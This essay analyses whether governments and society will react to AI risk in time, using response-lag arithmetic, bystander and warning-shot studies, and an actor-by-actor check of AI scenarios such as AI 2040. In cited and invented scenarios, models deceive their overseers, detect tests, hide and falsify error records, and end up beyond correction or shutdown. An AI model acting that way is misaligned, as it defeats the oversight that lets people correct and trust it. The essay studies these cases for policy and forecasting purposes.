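The best argument that society is responding to AI begins with how early it reacted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and just over three years later California had a binding law on the most powerful models in force. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years and came after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer, whereas AI has not yet caused a disaster on anything like the scale people fear. When Trump revoked Biden's order, three large states passed their own laws. Members of Congress are now discussing powers to block dangerous models, and a large majority of the public would accept slower progress in return for safety standards. Pressure to act has grown as the models have become more powerful, as Barnett predicted.

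The best argument that society is still asleep is that, even if nearly all of this is true, it has prevented little, if anything. No developer in the United States needs the government's permission to train or release a more powerful model. Employees who work with the strongest models say those models are unsafe, but their companies keep training them. The strictest bill would take effect a year and a half after it passed, while the share of Anthropic's research led by its own AI went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

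I think the first case is stronger on whether people will react, and the second is stronger on whether they are safe. Hobbhahn's story, in which the public forgets about AI within a week, already looks dated. The record so far fits quite well with a story in which lawsuits, hearings and polls showing public anger pile up for two years while the models keep improving.

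## When is a failure to react plausible?

Schubert never argued that people always act in time. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he lists five conditions that make it more likely that people will sleepwalk into a disaster:

1. It arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It may not happen at all, or the people who could stop it can't easily see it coming.
3. They can see it, but other concerns seem more urgent, especially to voters.
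4. Conflict gets in the way, or free-riding does, when everyone leaves the cost of prevention to others.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Speed and poor visibility keep people from noticing the danger in time. Schubert mentions advanced AI as a possible case of poor visibility, alongside the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks low salience also keeps people from noticing, "in a way", because they see the danger without taking it in. Conflict, free-riding and technical difficulty stop people who have noticed the danger from responding effectively.

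Schubert's guess that forecasters vary their assumptions too little matters most here. A writer who assumes a 40 percent chance of government inaction in every story is probably too pessimistic about the power-grid story, in which four hundred people die in public, and may be too optimistic about a story in which a model misbehaves inside its developer's data center and nobody outside hears of it.

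### How fast is too fast?

Suppose that a danger doubles every d months and that the response lag is L months. By the time the response takes effect, the danger has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the danger doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold (2⁶) in the 24 months a law might take, but only about 1.2-fold in the one month an emergency order might take. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a doubling time for the danger from AI, and "danger" could mean anything that grows steadily, such as the number of serious incidents per month.

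| Response | Lag | Danger doubles every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.0-fold |
| Quick law | 12 months | 8-fold | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Ordinary law | 24 months | 64-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Treaty | 60 months | 32,768-fold | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |

The same legislature, working equally hard, can look competent in the last column and hopeless in the first. Rearranging the formula gives a deadline. If the damage becomes irreversible once the danger reaches N times its present level, the response has to take effect within d × log₂N months. For a tenfold rise, that is about 13 months if the danger doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every year, so the two-year law is in time only in the slower case.

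The lag includes the time it takes to notice the danger, agree on a measure and carry it out. If the danger doubles every four months, finishing any of these stages four months sooner halves it. A regulator who learns of an incident two months late faces about 1.4 times as much danger.

The formula fails in several situations. Exponential growth doesn't last, so the treaty's 32,768-fold rise is as much a reason to doubt the formula as to doubt the treaty. If AI progress plateaued, a slow law might be good enough. Danger can also rise suddenly. A thief who publishes the weights of a dangerous model does most of the harm in one day, so even the emergency order comes too late.

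The doubling time can also shrink. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which one generation of models speeds up a company's AI research two to three times and the next generation speeds it up ten times. If the growth of the danger speeds up by the same factor, a doubling time of 12 months falls to 1.2 months. The danger then grows 1.8-fold in the month an order takes and about a million-fold in the two years a law takes.

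Rules written in advance can nearly eliminate the lag. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, so nobody has to make that decision during the crash. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar "red lines" for AI that would activate a prepared emergency plan. They pointed out in July 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report didn't cover risks from AI. But a prepared rule works only for dangers its writers anticipated, and somebody still has to notice that a model has crossed a red line.

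### Dangers that outsiders can't see

In the same scenario, tests inside the company show that the new model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it and can tell when they are testing it. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it was lying. The company keeps using the model for research because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead.

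In one story, a few employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to contact in the government or whether anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI until people lose control. They don't dismiss the idea, but they are busier with China and with terrorists who might misuse AI. This is a much better account of inaction than one in which the officials are simply fools, because everyone has a believable reason for doing too little.

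Wasil and colleagues suggest ways to make such a danger visible. A government agency could regularly interview employees at the leading developers and run a hotline staffed by people who would recognize an AI emergency. It could also place auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. Parts of this have since become law, such as California's whistleblower protections, or reached Congress, such as a draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

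The secrecy is also less complete than in the scenario, because employees have told reporters that the strongest internal models are hard to control. But outsiders can't check these claims without access to the models. Similarly, a legal deadline for reporting an incident doesn't help if the developer itself takes two months to discover it.

### No fire alarm

In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured advanced AI arriving as "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team of programmers combines some new insights with published research and works out of sight until its AI is smart enough to reprogram itself. Society's inaction is easy to explain in this case, because there is nothing to react to until the last weeks or hours. Barnett, who quotes the debate in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thinks that events have made this version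 very unlikely.

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

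If three students each had an independent 75 percent chance of speaking up, at least one would do so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone spoke up in only three of the eight groups. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tried to seem calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only calm faces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. He predicts that there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that it is coming.

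Even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Outsiders are in a worse position because they mostly lack the expert knowledge that a breakthrough depends on. Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and it will feel hard until the end. At one conference, most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

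Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts accepts that people probably do less about a danger when others are watching, but she doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people who do leave when an alarm rings have practiced since childhood, which supports the regular emergency drills that Wasil and colleagues want.

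Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously without any single decisive signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak up early, which makes it less embarrassing for others to do the same. Fear of embarrassment makes this process slower than it should be, but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process isn't obviously good enough for AI.

Events since 2017 fit her account better. Yudkowsky thought skeptics would accept that AGI was near only when AI seemed smart in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. ChatGPT then seemed smart in conversation to many people. They didn't all agree on what that meant, but even disputable evidence was enough to make many people react. Prominent scientists warned of extinction, legislatures debated AI, and most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned about it.

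Yudkowsky is still right that this has produced no agreement on how close the danger is or what to do about it. The researcher Paul Christiano agrees, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he expects no strong consensus until AI systems pose a meaningful risk to humanity's existence each year. The gradual process Grace describes also involves a delay before people respond, and nobody knows whether that delay is shorter than the time available.

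### Worried, but about something else

AI currently fits Schubert's third condition well, since most Americans say they worry about it but hardly any name it as the country's top problem.

A danger can remain a low political priority even after it has killed many people. President Biden's original plan for social spending included $30 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, but the money was cut during negotiations. A commenter on Soares (2022), *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recounts this and thinks advocates had done too little to build support among ordinary voters. Another commenter points out that Congress was still approving or discussing smaller sums. In an AI story, a senator could likewise be sincerely afraid of losing control of AI and still give up a safety provision in exchange for highway funding.

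### Rivals who would rather all stop

Suppose two AI developers each believe their own system would carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and their rival's a 20 percent risk. If either one stops, the other will go ahead. Both see the danger and would prefer that nobody built such a system, but each thinks that racing lowers the risk by 5 percentage points.

Now suppose that new evidence raises the two figures to 60 and 65 percent. Racing still seems to reduce the risk by 5 points, but an agreement to stop would now reduce it by 60 points instead of 15. The new evidence gives both developers a much stronger reason to negotiate, though no stronger reason to stop alone. A story in which evidence of danger keeps growing and nobody proposes a deal therefore needs an explanation.

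Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people concerned about AI exaggerate how hard restraint is and tend to treat any economic pressure as if it were unlimited. No country does much human cloning or gene editing, even though it might make the country more competitive, and this doesn't seem to be due to any explicit agreement between countries. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. In the United States, regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace adds that a machine likely to kill its makers has no economic value to them, so they would build it only by mistake or because they disagreed about the risk.

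Her examples show that governments and scientists often hold back a useful technology. They give less reason to expect restraint with AI, which already earns its developers a great deal of money and could give armies an advantage within a few years. Cloning offers nothing comparable in that time. In a passage quoted under Soares's post, Yudkowsky similarly suggests that nuclear weapons would have been harder to control if they had produced a stream of gold, and had ignited the atmosphere once somebody increased the flow past some unknown point.

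### Willing regulators, unsolved problems

A government can react early and forcefully and still not know what to require. Congress could, for example, pass a law requiring developers to show that a model won't deceive its operators before releasing it. But in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, no one could run a trustworthy test for deception, because the model can detect when scientists are testing it. It also suggests improvements to its own security, and the scientists don't always understand why those improvements should work.

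A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* writes that few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws. The commenter also interprets Anthropic's published reports as showing that justified confidence in its models' alignment is falling. If that interpretation is right, more laws won't provide the missing method for aligning these systems.

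Ozone depletion was technically easier to address because manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs. An AI regulator without a reliable test can only refuse every license or grant some that it can't justify. Refusing every license everywhere would prevent the disaster, so technical difficulty alone doesn't make a catastrophe inevitable. The danger arises when there is also a race, because each month of refusal then seems to give someone else the lead. A writer who relies on either technical difficulty or a race should probably show both.

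### Would a warning shot change their minds?

A slow takeoff is supposed to make the danger easier to notice, because weaker systems will probably cause accidents before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. Barnett expects researchers to use the time to demonstrate and study how models fail. An accident can also make AI a higher priority for voters. A slow takeoff does less to reduce free-riding, and it doesn't solve technical problems.

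Soares doubts that governments would make good use of an AI accident. In early 2021 he was telling people worried about AI to test this by trying to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If governments wouldn't restrain a few poorly funded scientists after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, he reasoned, they wouldn't restrain a huge industry after an AI accident. By 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

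His post links to what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. If a country is incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number, it won't become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to respond well would have fixed the problem earlier.

Readers replied that governments had acted firmly on other dangers, including the year 2000 bug and asteroids, which astronomers now track with public money. One quoted commenter argued that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so the failure on COVID-19 is only one example and leaves perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments will act sanely on AI. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything governments have managed, which would make past successes poor evidence.

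Another reader pointed out that Soares was judging very early, since campaigners expect a major reform to take six to ten years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, a partial response that falls well short of a worldwide ban. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a danger that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years.

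People can also explain a warning shot away. Elmore recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree they would want to stop everything if they ever saw a model deceive its trainers. When an experiment at Anthropic found such behavior, experts argued over whether it was the red line they had imagined, and the chance to act passed. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people know in advance what it would mean, recognize it quickly and know what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she already had firm views about what a talking computer would imply. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later.

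The most convincing incidents may come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model obviously trying to get past its developer's security and escape would persuade people. But by the time a model could do that, it might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way, and milder incidents probably wouldn't convince anyone. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply to the computer scientist, raises the same problem with his proposal to watch for "canaries", early signs that advanced AI is approaching. If AGI follows soon after these signs appear, people need to start worrying well before then.

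Governments may also answer a real warning with the wrong measure. Birkland gives the September 11 attacks as an example in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). He thinks the emergency services performed fairly well that day and the real failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the country's disaster agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Congress left out the FBI and the CIA, which had more power to prevent an attack but were better able to resist a merger. Attention and money shifted to terrorism, and the country became less prepared for natural disasters in the years before Hurricane Katrina.

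Birkland adds that FEMA's decline began before the attacks, and that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a better agency. But the reaction to September 11 was fast, expensive and popular, and a forecaster who predicted only that it would be strong would have missed the harm it did. After the deaths in the power-grid story, Congress could similarly impose strict new rules on utilities and leave the AI developer alone.

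An accident also shows what the technology can do. A general who sees an AI agent lock a country out of its own power grid may conclude that his side needs a better agent. The accident would give each government a new reason to race, even if everybody agreed about what had happened.

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that their political effects differ. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Birkland finds that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less concrete results, because its effects were less tangible and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power. The *Exxon Valdez* spill changed the law,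 even though Hobbhahn uses oil spills as his example of news that people quickly forget.

By this comparison, an AI accident is most likely to produce a law if it has visible victims, AI is not yet a partisan issue, and someone has already written the bill. Legislators had worked on oil spill legislation for 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and they still took about 17 months after the accident to pass the Oil Pollution Act. A danger that doubles every four months would grow 19-fold in 17 months.

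## How can a reader check the actors in an AI narrative?

A reader can check the actors in an AI story with a pen and a sheet of paper. Start by listing everyone who would gain or lose from the events, including anyone the story leaves out. Then mark the turning points, meaning the events that would make a sensible person reconsider what they were doing. At each turning point, ask six questions about each actor:

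1. What does it know by now?
2. What does it want?
3. What can it do?
4. How long would that take?
5. What does it do in the story?
6. What effect does that have?

From the answers, a reader can tell whether the story shows a reaction, explains why there is none, or does neither. Only the last counts against the story. A story can pass if a government bans a model too late, or if it does nothing because it never hears of the danger.

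Actors the story leaves out are easy to miss because the text gives the reader nothing to question. A reader can look for them by asking who pays for each event, who could sue and who would hear of it first. A story in which a developer triples its data centers in a year should at least mention the neighbors. Gardels notes in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that neighbors of data centers are already rebelling across the United States. Employees are actors too, as is any AI that can make plans. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

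For the first question, the reader should list only what the actor knows on that date, because the reader has usually seen things that the actor hasn't, such as the inside of the developer's data center when the actor is a senator. An explanation for inaction can be any of the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, such as speed or secrecy, but it has to be in the story or follow from its dates. If readers may supply their own excuses, every story passes. The explanation also has to last as long as the inaction does, so secrecy explains why the public is calm before a leak but not afterward.

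### Is the world in equilibrium?

The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals by writing them out as stories. One of its tests is to ask, "Is the world in equilibrium?" In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. A reader can apply this test by checking whether any actor has an obviously better move that it hasn't made. An equilibrium can be unpleasant, as when two developers race because neither dares to stop alone.

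The essay warns that people who propose an international agreement on AI safety may forget that the countries in it would otherwise be racing, and are probably looking for ways to break out. Suppose a country gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. Cheating pays if

(1 − q)G > qL

If a country gains G = 30 from undetected cheating and loses L = 10 when caught, a 50 percent chance of getting caught gives an expected gain of 15 − 5 = 10, so the country cheats. A 90 percent chance gives 3 − 9 = −6, so it complies. The break-even point is G/(G + L), or 75 percent. If the countries in a story keep the agreement although inspectors would catch only half of all cheating, the story isn't in equilibrium.

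The AI Futures Project ran into this problem while writing *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The correction also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

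The essay also quotes Gwern on plans to beat China to artificial general intelligence. Gwern imagines that the United States wins, Xi Jinping declares a national emergency, and China is a year away from having the same technology. The United States could spend that year sabotaging the Chinese projects, selling China a license or just enjoying the economic growth. China would respond differently to each, and a story that stops at the American victory leaves that response out.

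One reader objected that the equilibrium test does not work for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim rather than national interest. The reader argued that if Xi insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would change massively even though neither country's incentives had changed.

The AI Futures Project replied in the comments that it didn't think the world was in equilibrium, and that the test was a "sanity check" for plans. If a plan works only when a major actor goes strongly against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. A writer may assume that a president will behave irrationally, but should argue that he probably will, and in the way the plan requires. Likewise, according to a footnote to the essay, ignorance and failures to coordinate can keep actors from making their best move,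 but the writer should state them.

I think the reply is right, and the objection also shows how to answer the second question better. "The United States wants security" leaves out the person who makes the decision. "The president wants to win in November and hates to look weak" often leads to a different prediction. But whim can explain any behavior. A president who blocks a safety law out of spite might just as easily shut down a data center out of spite, and a writer who uses only the first possibility is choosing whims to suit the plot.

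Another commenter wrote that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without enforcement. This is relevant to the third question because a health minister may know about a dangerous model and want to stop it, but have no legal power over the company that built it.

### A story with four events

Here is an invented story to check:

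> In March 2028, an AI agent that handles billing for 600 American hospitals starts rejecting valid claims and hides the errors from its operators. The hospitals receive almost no money for three weeks, and some cancel operations. In May, a Senate committee questions the developer's chief executive. In June, the developer releases a stronger model. Within weeks, hospitals, banks and airlines around the world are using it. By January 2029, the model does most of the developer's research, and the company tells nobody. In September 2029, the developer's engineers discover that they can no longer correct the model or turn it off.

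A reader can use a real case to estimate how long reactions take. In February 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States, and many hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. The federal health department opened an investigation after three weeks, and senators questioned the parent company's chief executive after ten weeks.

The table covers the three months between the billing failure and the release of the stronger model.

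| Actor | Knows | Wants | Can do | Time needed | Does in the story | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The agent stopped payments and hid its errors | No second failure | Investigate, require backup systems | Weeks | Nothing | None | Unexplained |
| Legislature | What the news reports | To be seen to act | Hold hearings, pass a law | Ten weeks for a hearing, over a year for a law | Questions the chief executive | None by June | Reaction shown |
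| Customers and their insurers | How much money they lost | To avoid losing more | Sue, switch suppliers, refuse coverage | Days to months | Customers buy the stronger model | More firms depend on the developer | Unexplained |
| Rival developer | Its competitor has failed | New customers | Advertise a safer product | Days | Nothing | None | Unexplained |
| Foreign government | Its own hospitals don't use the agent | To protect them | Restrict the agent | Weeks | Nothing | None | Absence explained |
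| Public | Hospitals canceled operations | Hospitals that work | Complain, protest, vote | Days, or until November | Nothing | None | Unexplained |

The customers would have made the same purchase if nothing had gone wrong, so it isn't a reaction. The Senate hearing counts as a reaction even though it achieves nothing. The foreign government has little reason to act yet, because the failure affected only American hospitals.

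Repeating the questions for the other two periods gives these verdicts:

| Actor | March to June 2028 | June 2028 to January 2029 | January to September 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Unexplained | Unexplained | Explained by secrecy |
| Legislature | Reaction shown | Explained by the dates | Explained by secrecy |
| Customers and their insurers | Unexplained | Unexplained | Explained by secrecy |
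| Rival developer | Unexplained | Unexplained | Explained by secrecy |
| Foreign government | Explained by location | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Public | Unexplained | Unexplained | Explained by secrecy |

Ten of the eighteen absences or reactions are unexplained, and most of those ten come before January 2029. The ending has fewer problems than the summer before it, even though the ending sounds like the most far-fetched part of the story.

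Some of these judgments depend on the scenario's dates. If a law on AI agents took 17 months to pass, as the Oil Pollution Act did, it would pass in August 2029, one month before the engineers lose control, so it isn't strange that no law exists by January 2029. But a presidential election takes place in November 2028, and it would be odd if nobody asked the candidates about the hospitals.

The last verdict on the foreign government is debatable. Secrecy explains why the public knows nothing, but intelligence services exist to uncover such secrets, and the leading AI developers would be an obvious target. A reader who thinks the company could keep its secret even from spies would mark the government's absence as explained.

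The developer's employees are missing from the story. In the last period, secrecy explains why five actors do nothing, but the secrecy lasts only as long as the employees stay silent. If one of them called a journalist in February 2029, all five explanations would fail at once, so the writer needs to say why none of them does.

### Adding the reactions

The writer can repair the story by letting the actors react:

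> After the billing failure in March 2028, the health department opens an investigation and requires hospitals to keep a backup system. A rival developer promises to pay for any losses its own agent causes, and a third of the hospitals switch. Insurers refuse to cover the rest unless outside experts test the next model, so the developer postpones its release from June 2028 to January 2029. Foreign governments run their own tests before letting their banks and airlines use the model. Both presidential candidates promise to license AI models, and Congress passes a law in August 2029. Hospitals and banks lobbied for protection from faulty products, so the law covers models that companies sell but not those they use internally. With fewer customers to serve, the developer moves its spare computing power to its own research. By August, the model does most of that research. Two employees warn the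 Senate, whose lawyers find that nobody has the power to intervene. A foreign intelligence service also learns of the research, and its government tells its own developers to hurry. In April 2030, the engineers lose control of the model.

All the actors now react, and the disaster comes only seven months later. But its cause has changed from general indifference, which gives a legislator nothing specific to fix, to a law that doesn't cover internal use. A legislator could draft a fix for that law in an afternoon, though passing it might take longer.

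The writer also has to accept that adding the missing reactions may prevent the disaster. If two-thirds of the hospitals had switched, the developer might have gone bankrupt before it could finish the stronger model. Adjusting each reaction until the planned ending returns would only hide the original fault.

### Explaining why nobody reacts

The other repair keeps the plot and supplies reasons:

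> In March 2028, the billing agent fails in the same week that a criminal gang attacks several hospital networks. Because the agent has altered its own records, investigators blame the gang for the failure. The health department tells hospitals to improve their defenses against hackers. Insurers charge more for covering cyberattacks, and hospitals buy the stronger model because it is good at stopping them. Foreign governments warn their banks about the gang. The public is angry at the gang, and by November the election is about a recession. The rival developer suspects the truth but has found the same fault in its own agent, so it says nothing. In January 2029, only thirty employees know how much of the research the model does. Their managers have told them, falsely, that the government knows and approves. A foreign spy at the company works on another floor and hasn't found out.

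Most of these actors are reacting to hackers, because they falsely believe hackers are the danger. This one belief explains the conduct of the regulator, the customers, their insurers, the foreign governments and the public.

One explanation for why several actors fail to respond is better than a separate excuse for each. If a writer invents five independent excuses, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, all five will hold only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A single cover-up with a 20 percent chance of succeeding would explain the inaction of all five actors and is about six times as likely.

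The cover-up also has to last for the 18 months from March 2028 to September 2029. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that someone discovers the altered records, the cover-up has about a 40 percent chance of lasting that long (0.95¹⁸), and the chance that the whole explanation holds falls from 20 percent to 8 percent. The story is now consistent, but it describes a much less likely future than the original seemed to, which looked more general only because it gave no reasons that a reader could doubt.

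### Rescues without a cause

Hopeful stories can contain the opposite fault, where actors suddenly respond for no clear reason. A government may ignore every danger for three chapters and then sign a treaty in the fourth, although it has learned nothing new, or the public may suddenly start taking the danger seriously. A reader can ask the same six questions of these stories, and can also ask what changed just before the rescue and what the people who lose by it do.

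Real political reversals usually have a cause that a writer could state in one sentence. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives several examples. The September 11 attacks reversed President George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hope for a stable relationship with Moscow that would free it to concentrate on China. In each case, one can name the event, the government and the plan it gave up.

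*AI 2040* is a good test because the rescue in its story is a treaty. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. *AI 2040* states this assumption openly, so America's sudden good sense is exempt from the check, just as inaction is in a no-policy baseline. China, the companies and the countries in between still belong in the table.

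China is a fairly responsive actor in the story. It has reason to sign the deal because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The story also allows for China to cheat. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. They assume that China secretly uses the remaining 1.5 percent to build a military AI, which they estimate would take more than a decade to become decisive. They plan to finish the most important safety work before then.

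*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, questions whether China would see the need for a deal. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, robots, power plants and much else, and a confident rising power may not believe that a few months' lag in AI will ruin it. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but pointed out that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The equilibrium test should work this way, by tracking how a change in one actor's position changes what the other wants.

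Friedman makes a stronger criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. He also objects to what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics, in which Chinese leaders will want the treaty once they understand superintelligence. They might understand it perfectly and still prefer a weaker AI that they control to a better one that foreigners inspect. So a new entry under "knows" in the table doesn't automatically change the entry under "wants". Many stories about a public awakening also assume that everyone who learns the facts will agree with the author.

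The AI companies are harder to account for. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the authors as expecting "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies", but notes that they don't pursue this because they assume that America acts well. Even under a wise president, rich companies could still sue or pay for the other candidate's advertisements. Friedman adds that Congress controls the money, courts would hear the property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

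A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the government in the story never considers an obvious move, taking over the AI companies, even though people dislike them and both presidential candidates in 2028 propose increasingly dramatic measures on AI. The reader thought the legal means existed and that promising a takeover would beat any subtler promise in an election. A scenario doesn't have to include a takeover, but if its candidates compete to propose the most dramatic measures, it should explain why neither proposes one.

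Smaller countries fare worst. Under the plan, China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's rival could seize them if the treaty collapsed. Canada and Mongolia receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy, which gives their governments a reason to agree. But no Canadian voter in the story seems to mind hosting data centers that America plans to seize if the treaty fails. Friedman complains that the plan treats both countries as convenient locations.

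The authors consider the rescue unlikely. They put the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent in the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Friedman cites their estimate that such an agreement would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 3 to 10 percent chance that a deal happens and is still in good shape a decade later.

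Daniel Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he hopes for to that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two hostile governments coordinated their war plans while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The precedent shows that hostile governments can start to cooperate. Their cooperation also had an unmistakable cause, since Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States.

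The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends sudden turns with the example of COVID-19. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have believed that lockdowns would last for months or that governments would pay out trillions of dollars, and he admits that he didn't foresee the payments. A writer may therefore include a reaction that looks absurd today, but the story also needs an event that would cause it, as the virus caused the payments.

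Vitalik Buterin has suggested that people who disagree about AI could settle now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and promise to take a slowdown seriously if enough of them occurred. Skeptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to occur, and people worried about AI could accept because they expect them to. In a story, such a pact would explain why opponents of a slowdown give way in the same month. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines on AI.

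The four-event story could also end hopefully. In September 2029, just as the engineers are losing control, the United States and China sign a verified pause and shut the model down together. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology to verify such a pause would take one to two years to develop, so someone must have started work on it between September 2027 and September 2028. The hospital failure falls within that period, but a billing problem would be a weak reason for two rival powers to start preparing for arms control. The writer needs either a more frightening event in 2028 or an official who had already been asking for money to develop the technology.

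## Can the check be made systematic?

Two careful readers can fill in the same table of actors differently. If one thinks a foreign spy would have discovered the developer's secret research and the other doesn't, they will reach opposite verdicts on the same government. Scenario planners have methods that make people write down such judgments one at a time, so that others can dispute them.

### Ruling out pairs

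Morphological analysis starts with a list of uncertain factors and a few possible outcomes for each. People compare the outcomes two at a time and rule out any pair that couldn't coexist. This leaves every combination that contains no ruled-out pair.

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method in 2023 to narrow its 32 combinations of AI outcomes to 13. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) says officials had grouped 27 narrower uncertainties into the five factors behind these combinations, and it calls the choice of only two extreme outcomes for each factor "unrealistically binary".

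A few judgments can decide which combinations remain. Ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ = 8 ways. Four exclusions can reduce the 32 to 13. A single mistaken exclusion can therefore wrongly remove as many as eight combinations. For instance, officials might have ruled out very capable AI that hardly anybody uses. In its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI gets used more, but concedes that legal or cultural barriers could prevent this.

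Comparing pairs saves a lot of work when there are many outcomes. The 2026 update has six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. That is too many stories to read, but there are only 375 pairs of outcomes to judge.

Checking outcomes in pairs can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose a scenario has visible AI disasters, voters who punish politicians for ignoring disasters, and weak rules. Any two of these could coexist. Rules can stay weak after a disaster if voters don't care, or under demanding voters if there hasn't been a disaster. All three together are hard to believe, but the scenario still passes the pairwise check.

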